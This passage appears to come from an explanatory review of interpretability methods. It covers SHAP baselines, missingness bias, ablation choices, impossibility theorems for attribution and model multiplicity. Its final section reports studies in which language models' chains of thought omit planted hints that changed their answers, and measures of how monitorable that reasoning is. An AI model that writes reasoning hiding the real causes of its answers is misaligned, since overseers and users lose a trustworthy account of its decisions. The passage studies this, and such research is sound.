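The two models give the same output for every review that could have appeared in training, so neither the training loss nor a test on similar reviews can distinguish them. But for a review with both words, SHAP gives each word 1 under model A, as before, and ½(2 − (−3)) + ½(2 − 2) = 2.5 under model B. The whole difference comes from v(∅), the output for a kind of review that never appeared in training.

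Someone who checked only whether the scores match the effect of the joint removal would find nothing wrong, because they correctly predict a drop of 2 for model A and 5 for model B. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it does not test the unseen review. Its scores of 0 are valid and correct for single removals, but they miss the joint effect in both models. A model can also behave differently on artificial test inputs than on real ones.

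Suppose the training set also includes reviews with neither word, and the model learns a logit of 0 for them. That rules out model B and makes the baseline valid. SHAP then gives each word 1, as Integrated Gradients did, but these scores are still wrong by 1 about the effect of removing either word alone. A valid baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that SHAP scores match the effect of removing a word, because SHAP averages an order in which the word adds 2 with one in which it adds nothing.

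### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Most versions of SHAP fill the gaps with values drawn from a dataset and average the outputs. The marginal version holds the inputs in S at their actual values and draws the rest from the dataset as a whole. The conditional version draws the rest only from examples that match the review on S. In symbols, with R for the remaining inputs,

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] (marginal)

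v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S] (conditional).

The two differ when inputs go together. Suppose that half of all reviews contain both "excellent" and the director's name, that the other half contain neither, and that "superb" never occurs. The toy scorer ignores the director's name. For a review with both, the values are:

| Inputs held at their actual values | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
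| none | 1 | 1 |
| "excellent" | 2 | 2 |
| director's name | 1 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The marginal scores are 1 for "excellent" and 0 for the director's name. The conditional scores are ½ each, because knowing that the review names the director tells us that it also contains "excellent". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this form to argue for marginal values. Its argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does we should set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are, however the features relate in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values were the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to "improve" the approximation were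 moving away from the goal.

They also tested this on linear models, where the true contribution of input j is its coefficient times its difference from the average. Marginal values were closer to the truth than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on a dataset of smartphone sensor readings. But a linear model extrapolates along the same straight line everywhere, so the experiment couldn't reveal the main drawback of marginal values, which is that they depend on how the model behaves on odd combinations of inputs.

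The table's third row shows this drawback. To compute the marginal value for the director's name alone, SHAP has to insert the name into reviews without "excellent", a combination that never occurs in the data. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. Computing marginal values requires running the model on rows where the product is wrong, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates. They call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

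Conditional values stay closer to real data but need a model of how the inputs depend on one another, with a separate distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets of inputs. They also depend on the choice of columns. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a column changes the scores even though the model's predictions stay the same. If the model adds two unrelated columns, copying one of them halves its score. Two fairness audits of the same function could report different scores for a sensitive attribute because they included different columns.

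It can still make sense to credit inputs that the model ignores. A lender's model may never receive an applicant's race but rely on a postcode that reveals it, and an auditor looking for such proxies will want a method that reports indirect influence. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates direct from indirect influence, but it needs causal knowledge about the features, which the model can't provide. Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which they are zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative, by their definition, about decision trees unless the trees are shallow.

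### What blacked-out images do to a classifier

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much a bad baseline can distort a real model's predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They blacked out square patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and passed the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Depending on which patches they removed, the network classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Across the collection, as more patches were blacked out, predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and many changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

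The bias also affects explanations. LIME needs a colour for the regions it switches off. Across all pairs of eight colours, its top-ranked regions for ResNet-50 agreed hardly more than random ones did. Removing the regions LIME ranked highest also changed the network's prediction about as fast as removing random regions, so the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

Vision transformers fared much better. They treat image patches as tokens, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them. The predictions then mostly stayed the same or moved to related classes, and LIME's explanations beat random ones. LIME's perfect consistency across fill colours proves little, because dropping tokens involves no colour. The transformer handled missing patches sensibly without any training on images with patches removed, whereas ResNet-50 needed such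 training before its predictions became stable. Under a literal reading of the Guide Labs definition, the transformer still fails on validity. Training on an intervention is best read as a way to guarantee that a model can handle it, since a model may also cope with interventions that its training never covered.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report the same kind of distortion in medicine. A classifier that correctly found a brain tumour switched to "healthy" after they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the made-up string UNKWORDS. To measure the bias, they compared how often the model chose each answer before and after masking. Other replacements, such as dropping the words from the text, gave inconsistent results.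 They also cite earlier studies that found importance scores varied drastically with the replacement.

### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Researchers who ablate parts of a network face the same choice, because a component's output has no natural "off" value. Zero ablation sets the output to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some set of texts. Resample ablation copies in the value from a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model and lists two more options: a constant chosen to raise the model's loss the least, and random noise added to the input embeddings.

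The toy scorer shows how much this can matter. Its logit is 2a, where a is 1 whenever a review contains a word of praise. We can ablate a in a review where a = 1.

| Reviews in the dataset | Drop after zero ablation | Drop after mean ablation | Average drop after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contain praise | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half contain praise | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When every review contains praise, a is a constant. Zero ablation then removes the whole logit, while the other two leave it unchanged. Neither result is a mistake. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to separate one group of attention heads from another. It therefore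 treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads, not of how much they contribute in normal operation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts all three methods on one scale. Take a matched pair of inputs on which a component has the values a_T and a_F, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a_F − a_T. Overwriting the first value with v amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where +1 leaves the component unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it halfway. If the two values are 5 and 3, mean ablation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives −4, far outside the range between the two inputs. Zero is neutral only when the midpoint happens to be zero, and the paper finds that this is rare for components that specialise in a task.

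The choice of replacement value changes published conclusions about circuits, the small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components of a proposed circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher figure is less trustworthy because zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that suppress the answer, which can raise its logit above that of the intact model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds its circuits with resampled values. After a switch to mean ablation, a circuit for completing code documentation scored 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B, but a circuit with the same size setting scored 0.00 on Llama-3.2-3B.

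A finding can even appear or vanish depending on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared how well circuits perform on the band of inputs used to find them and on other bands. Under resampling, the circuits had a small advantage on their own band, which was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model (p between 0.094 and 0.211). Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two of the models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values, not from real specialisation.

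Some results depend less on the replacement value. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) identified attention heads in two Llama models with mean ablation, then repeated its tests with zeros. Removing the chosen heads still did the most damage on average. The reverse test, keeping only the selected heads, gave less consistent results, and a group of heads with almost no measured effect scored well on it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) studied damage to a model's weights instead of its activations. Replacing weights with their overall average gave nearly the same result as zeroing them, with a median gap of 0.008 on a logarithmic scale. The averages were tiny, so zero was already a typical value. Using column averages differed more from zeroing, with a gap of 0.190.

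### Training the model on gaps

The direct remedy is to train the model on inputs with words missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. RoBERTa's original training masks only around 15% of the words, and a model may lose the ability to handle masks when it is later fine-tuned on a specific task. The paper therefore adds masking to fine-tuning. Half the examples in every batch stay intact. For each of the others, the procedure picks a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the words at random. The examples keep their correct labels, so the model learns to give its best answer from the remaining words.

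Fine-tuning on masked text did not reduce average performance on intact text across 16 datasets. With every word masked, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common answer, a clear sign of extrapolation, while models fine-tuned on masked text did as well as that guess. A statistical test also compared each network's internal values on masked text with those on randomly masked validation data. Only the models fine-tuned on masked text passed consistently when the masked words were the ones an explanation had picked out. Passing such a test doesn't prove that there is no problem.

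Masking methods gained most. Each method was scored on how much faster performance falls when its chosen words are removed than when random words are. On film-review sentiment, the method that removes one word at a time scored 51.6, Integrated Gradients scored 31.8, and gradient times input scored −3.7, which is worse than random. On a question-answering task, however, Integrated Gradients and single-word removal scored about the same, at 40.3 and 40.2. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not directly compare these results with a normally fine-tuned model because they consider masking tests on such a model invalid, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new training.

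The method has moderate drawbacks. Training can take about twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial datasets the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train stably. The method also needs a model that already has a mask token. Chat models predict the next word and have no such token, and the researchers left them to future work. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have since extended the approach by masking from pretraining onward. Masks may also help less with newer models. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on masked questions, biases of 0.17 and 0.15 remained on two medical question sets, where 0 would mean no shift in the answers. The same kind of fine-tuning left three image classifiers with biases between 0.0007 and 0.027.

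A more basic objection is that the explanation now describes a different model. The training reviews for models A and B all contained praise, and if the models' logit of 2 is well calibrated, about 88% of those reviews are positive. Fine-tuning with masks would teach both models to give the same 88%, a logit of 2, when both words are masked. SHAP would then give each word a score of 0 in both models. These scores no longer depend on an arbitrary extrapolation, and they correctly predict the effect of every removal in the fine-tuned models. But removing both words still lowers the original A's logit by 2 and the original B's by 5.

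Madsen, Reddy and Chandar answer that the fine-tuned model should be the one people use, so that the model studied is also the model deployed. Their method differs from tests that retrain a copy of the model for each explanation and measure the copy. It works for a developer who can choose how to fine-tune, but not for an auditor who receives a finished model or someone who can access it only through a company's interface.

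For those cases, Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute than retraining. They leave the model unchanged and fit a small correction to its logits, Wz + b, so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the model's answer for the intact one. On several of their datasets this reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, and the corrected classifiers were at least as accurate as the originals. But masking may remove the decisive evidence from an input, and the correction is still trained to reproduce the original answer. For models A and B, which call every training review positive, the best correction is to answer "positive" whatever is missing. Measured bias would then fall to zero, and so would the score of every word. Sridhar and colleagues also recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing words. A SHAP score compares outputs with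 and without a word, so it may then compare two differently corrected models.

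## Could a better scoring formula for inputs give a guarantee?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are popular partly because they have formal properties that seem to provide the guarantee other scores lack. Bilodeau and colleagues (preprint 2022, final version 2024) prove that two of these properties are not enough to answer many questions about a model.

### Completeness and linearity

Completeness, the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients, also applies when the baseline is a distribution of inputs, as in SHAP. The scores φ₁ to φₚ of the p inputs then add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

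φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X follows the baseline distribution.

Linearity concerns models in which the inputs don't interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A method is linear if it gives input j the same score in such a model as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. For these models, the two properties together determine every score:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

The marginal version of SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME don't have them.

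Completeness guarantees that the attribution scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline, but people often use the scores to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patient survival. A bank customer might similarly take a positive attribution for her credit score to mean that raising it would improve her chance of a loan.

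### One score, opposite behaviour

A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The graph of each model below consists of straight lines between the listed points, with the last line extended beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Complete score | Output as the input rises past 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rises |
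| g | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| h | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| k | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | rises |

Any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in f, g and h, because the score of a single input must equal the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0. Yet a customer who wanted a higher output should raise the input for f and lower it for g, while a small increase would do nothing for h. The input to k gets a score of 0, although near 1 the output of k responds to it exactly as the output of f does.

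The scores correctly predict the effect of resetting the input to 0, which lowers the output by 1 for f, g and h and leaves it unchanged for k. A complete score for a single input meets agreement if the intervention family contains only a reset to the baseline. The scores go wrong when used to predict the effect of a smaller change.

### The theorem as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near x, for instance rising or falling in input j. Her rule may be as elaborate as she likes and may involve tossing a coin. Its specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "rising", in the worst case over all rising models. Its sensitivity is the same for "falling". For any complete and linear method,

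specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the model can reach equality. She could answer "rising" every time, which gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, or toss a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about. A single training example outside it is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear, or made of straight pieces, outside it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, compute only piecewise linear functions, and large enough ones can compute any of them.

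The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near x and any score φ, we can build a model that depends only on input j, shows that behaviour near xⱼ, and then runs in a straight line out towards the baseline. We set the line's slope so that the average output over the baseline is f(x) − φ. Completeness and linearity then force the score to be φ, whatever the model does near x. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score, and any rule based on the score must answer the same way for both. If the rule answers "falling" with probability t, it is right about the falling model with probability t and about the rising one with probability 1 − t. These probabilities add up to 1, the same as for random guessing.

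The theorem covers continuous inputs, such as income or pixel brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word has only two values, present or absent, but the same kind of ambiguity arises with just two words. The following example compares three scorers on a review that contains both "excellent" and "superb", using the review that contains neither as the baseline.

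| Scorer | Logit with neither word | Logit with one word | Logit with both | SHAP score of each word | Drop after removing one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The words add up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words are needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients also gives each word a score of 1 in all three if the logits are 2 · min(1, x1 + x2), x1 + x2 and 2 · x1 · x2. Removing "excellent" would lower these logits by 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so no one can work out the drop from the scores (1, 1) alone.

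### Eight datasets

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks resemble the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and took 20 test examples. The networks' accuracy ranged from 80% for credit approvals and photographs to 100% for wine. For abalone, where the network predicts a number, they measured squared error instead.

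They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 such variants. These runs showed whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than it does in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to answer the same two questions from the scores alone, using 40 different thresholds.

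SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to its average than with one that set every feature to its minimum. The paper presents these results as curves without summary scores, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are.

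The image result needs some caution, because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them at a time. People who look at a heat-map usually want to know whether a region matters, which the experiment didn't test. The tabular data is closer to real use, since a customer can ask about her income separately from her age.

### Cases outside the theorem

Linear models are exempt because they violate the richness assumption. If a linear model's output rises with an input near x, it rises with that input everywhere, so the score reveals the direction. But linearity doesn't guarantee that the score shows which inputs are related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients for giving non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus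 background noise and another records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second gets a non-zero score even though that reading alone doesn't help predict the signal. The score is faithful to the model, which does use the reading, but it misleads someone who wants to find out what is related to the signal.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based rule can also detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1. Complete and linear methods can't beat guessing on this task, however small the neighbourhood, because their scores depend on a baseline far from the input.

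The theorem also allows a method to work well on average, if something is known about which models are likely. But even for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.19a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens 31% of the time.

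The proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, but the statement of the result omits this assumption. If the baseline is always 0.9, the score becomes 0.19a − 0.1 and the signs differ for less than 1% of the models. A baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a gradient, so average performance depends heavily on the user's choice of baseline.

A method that drops completeness or linearity avoids this theorem but can still fall under others. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Han and colleagues that for any perturbation-based method there is some neighbourhood in which the scores don't match the model. They also cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the best direction in which to change the input switches.

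### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then answering it by running the model. To find out whether the output of model g rises or falls around 1, a user can run it at 0.9 and 1.1, without computing a score. The outputs are 1.2 and 0.8, so it falls.

They also calculate how many runs a guarantee takes. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to δ ever increases the output by ε or more, as opposed to never changing it. Suppose too that the output can't change faster than L per unit. If the output is higher by ε at some point, it must still be higher than it started for a distance of ε/L on either side. A randomly chosen value therefore detects the increase with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n random values detect it with probability

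1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the increase, and five runs have a 92% chance of detecting it at least once. If the feature has no effect, no run will detect an increase.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, the chance per run is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The paper estimates that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90%, but its formula gives 88% for that number and requires about 22,000 runs for 90%. For twenty features, it requires over 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing the runs can do much better.

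Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the peak lies away from the ends of the range. If the output is highest at one end, only half of the stretch around the peak falls inside the range, and the chance per run drops to 20% for one feature. With ten features that all peak at an end of their ranges, the test would need about 22 million runs. The user must also know L, which the owner of a finished network may not. Each run is also an intervention, so its result is an extrapolation if the altered input is unlike the training data.

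### Equally good models with different reasons

The discussion so far concerns one fixed model, but many models may fit the same data almost equally well while working differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Suppose "excellent" and "superb" always occur together in the training reviews. Then a scorer with the logit 2x1 and one with the logit 2x2 make identical predictions on all those reviews, but a faithful attribution scores the words (2, 0) for the first scorer and (0, 2) for the second.

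The effect appears in medicine. *Signal or noise?* trained networks from different random seeds to classify electrocardiograms. All performed well, but the attribution maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, the correlation was 0.57. The paper notes that networks that compute the same function ought to get the same attributions. But networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions, so two different maps could each be right about their own network. Either way, one map is weak evidence about which part of a heartbeat matters medically.

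Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn this observation into a theorem about feature rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint dated 22 May 2026. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it orders features by that model's importance scores, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether scores add up. Their "faithful" is also weaker than agreement, because a ranking can match the scores even if the scores don't predict what the model does.

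The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some pair of models orders them in opposite ways. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take features j and k, a model that scores j above k, and another that scores k above j.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j.
3. A stable ranking must then put j first for both models.
4. A ranking faithful to the second model must put k first, which is a contradiction.

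The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, since one fixed list can't match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple and compare it to Arrow's theorem on voting.

A survey by Caraker and colleagues indicates how often the assumption holds in practice. They trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by SHAP. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a breast cancer dataset, the models split almost evenly on how to order two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, with 48% ordering them one way. The preprint's introduction describes the survey as finding that the most important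 feature changes in 68% of datasets, which is a much stronger claim, because the survey also counts swaps between minor features.

Even when two features are correlated, most models will agree on which matters more if the features differ enough in their effect on the outcome. How large the difference has to be is unclear, because the preprint gives conflicting figures. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, one table lists a swap rate of 48% and another lists 0%, for what seems to be the same kind of experiment.

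### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose leaving some pairs of features unranked. Their method, DASH, trains many models from different seeds, computes the average size of each feature's SHAP values in each model, then averages these over the models. If the difference between two features' averages is small compared with its variation across models, the user reports a tie. The aim is for a lender whose models disagree about whether income or debt matters more to name both.

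Averaging over models does make rankings more reproducible. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, features in the same correlated group swapped places 18.7% of the time with one model and 3.7% with an average of 25. The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that its stability score rose from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data. On California house price data it rose only from 0.97 to 0.98, since there was little instability to remove. According to the preprint's summary, the swap rate is below 1% with 25 models or more. But for the two measurements of tumour size, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50.

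The average also doesn't describe the model in use. For the scorers 2x1 and 2x2, it gives each word a score of 1. Removing "superb" from a review leaves the first scorer's logit unchanged and lowers the second's by 2, so the average is wrong about both. It is a reasonable summary of what this kind of training tends to produce, which may be what a researcher looking for medically important features wants. But a customer refused by one particular model needs an explanation of that model.

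The same distinction weakens the preprint's claim that SHAP-based audits for discrimination amount to a coin flip when features are correlated. If a model relies on postcode and a retrained version relies on income, two audits that reach different conclusions may both be right. Caraker and colleagues note that the ranking is reproducible for a fixed model, and that the instability arises when someone retrains or compares models. An audit can test a deployed model directly, but its result may not carry over to the next version.

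### What the proof checker covers

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. They report 305 theorems and lemmas that rest on 16 axioms. The four-step argument uses none of these axioms, but it assumes that disagreeing models exist. Lean confirms the reasoning, which a reader can also check by hand, but it can't confirm that real models meet this assumption.

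Other results depend on further assumptions, including an axiom that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In the paper's own tests, the ratio of importance to splits varied by about 35% of its average for the shallowest trees and 66% for deeper ones, and the paper presents the resulting formulas as rough estimates. Formalising the work in Lean exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. A proof checker cannot test the survey of datasets or the experiments with DASH.

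The authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and no outside assessment of the preprint appears to have been published by early October 2026. The preprint also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although their paper proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

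## Does a written chain of thought report how the answer was reached?

Unlike a heat-map or a feature list, a chain of thought is already in words that a reader can follow, so many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 of them also presented the text as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

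### Two routes from question to answer

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The model then computes its answer from both the question and the reasoning. The question can therefore influence the answer directly or through the written reasoning, and the reasoning may describe only one of these influences, or neither.

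A chain of thought is an input to the answer and can change it, whereas probes and attribution scores play no part in the computation they describe. Madsen and colleagues say that training does not structurally couple the text to the computation. That is right if they mean that training doesn't make the text describe the computation, but the text can still affect it.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it learns to write the kind of explanation people write. Developers of reasoning models then use reinforcement learning, which often rewards a correct final answer. Under that reward, two chains of thought that end in the same correct answer score equally, even if only one gives the real reason for the answer.

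Suppose the film-review scorer writes a sentence before it gives its score. Let t be 1 if the sentence concludes that the review is positive, let d be 1 if the scorer detects praise in the review directly, and let the logit be

2 · min(1, t + d).

For a review that contains "excellent", both t and d are 1 and the logit is 2. The sentence alone would also have produced a logit of 2, but deleting it leaves the logit at 2, which suggests that it has no effect. This is the same redundancy as with the two words of praise.

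Now suppose the sentence reads "The review is positive because it names the director". It still sets t to 1, so it can cause the answer while giving a false reason. Whether the answer depends on the text is therefore a separate question from whether the text gives the real reasons. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "post-hoc reasoning", a narrower term than "post-hoc explanation", for text that a model writes after its conclusion is settled. According to the paper, post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

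A chain of thought contains no scores, but it implies predictions that we can test against the model's behavior. If a prompt includes a professor's opinion but the chain of thought argues only from the facts in the question, a reader will expect the same answer without the opinion. If removing the opinion changes the answer, that prediction was wrong.

### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues built biases into multiple-choice prompts, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

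Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, turned this design into a score for reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of code that seemed to leak the answer. They counted only cases where the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The raw score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

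Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so Chen, Benton and colleagues divided the raw score by an estimate of the share of switches that the hint caused:

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p),

where n is the number of options, p is the rate of switching to the hinted option, and q is the rate of switching to any other option. With four options, p = 30% and q = 10%, the two other options attract 5% each. Chance therefore accounts for about 5 of every 30 switches to the hinted option, and α is 0.83. A raw score of 20% becomes 24%. On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%.

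These rates depend heavily on how the test is run. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint influenced. It gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and the language model that judged the texts used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at this higher rate, the reasoning left out the hint in about one in four influenced answers.

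*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines the cases, 67–76% of the total, where a misleading cue didn't change a correct answer. Many models left the cue out there too, which the paper counts as hidden unfaithfulness. But if the cue had no effect, a chain of thought that omits it correctly implies that the answer didn't depend on it. Such omissions show that a model doesn't always mention what is in its prompt, which is weaker evidence that its written reasoning is unfaithful.

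### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful text with incomplete text. A model's computation is spread over a great many numbers, so a few sentences about it must leave something out. They ran the hint test on three small models from Meta and Google, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the chains it had rejected:

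- Replace the chain with three dots. It counts as faithful if the answer changes.
- Fine-tune the model to unlearn one step of the reasoning, then ask for the answer without a chain. The chain counts as faithful if unlearning any of its steps changes the answer.

Replacing the chain with dots reversed the verdict on more than 20% of the rejected chains in many settings and on 60% in one. Unlearning reversed the verdict on at least half of the testable chains for Llama-3.2-3B and on a smaller share for Gemma-3-4B.

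These results are compatible with those of the hint test because both alternative tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, while the hint test measures whether a reader would learn about a particular cause. A chain of thought that argues for option B because a hint pointed to B can produce the answer without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this pattern using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the part that doesn't. Hints that the text never mentioned still affected the answer partly through the text. This suggests that the chain influences the answer, but it doesn't help a reader work out what the answer would have been without the hint.

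Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether responses omitted hints because of limited space. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, and they conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But 16 responses would also reach almost 0.9 if each had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads only one. The chance stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra responses made little difference for hints in the question's metadata or marked by black squares, which by their own reasoning suggests genuine unfaithfulness.

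### Ordinary questions

In hint tests, researchers plant a cause for the model's answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without doing this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes". Each model answered every question ten times.

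A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if it met three criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points. The model also had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
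|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
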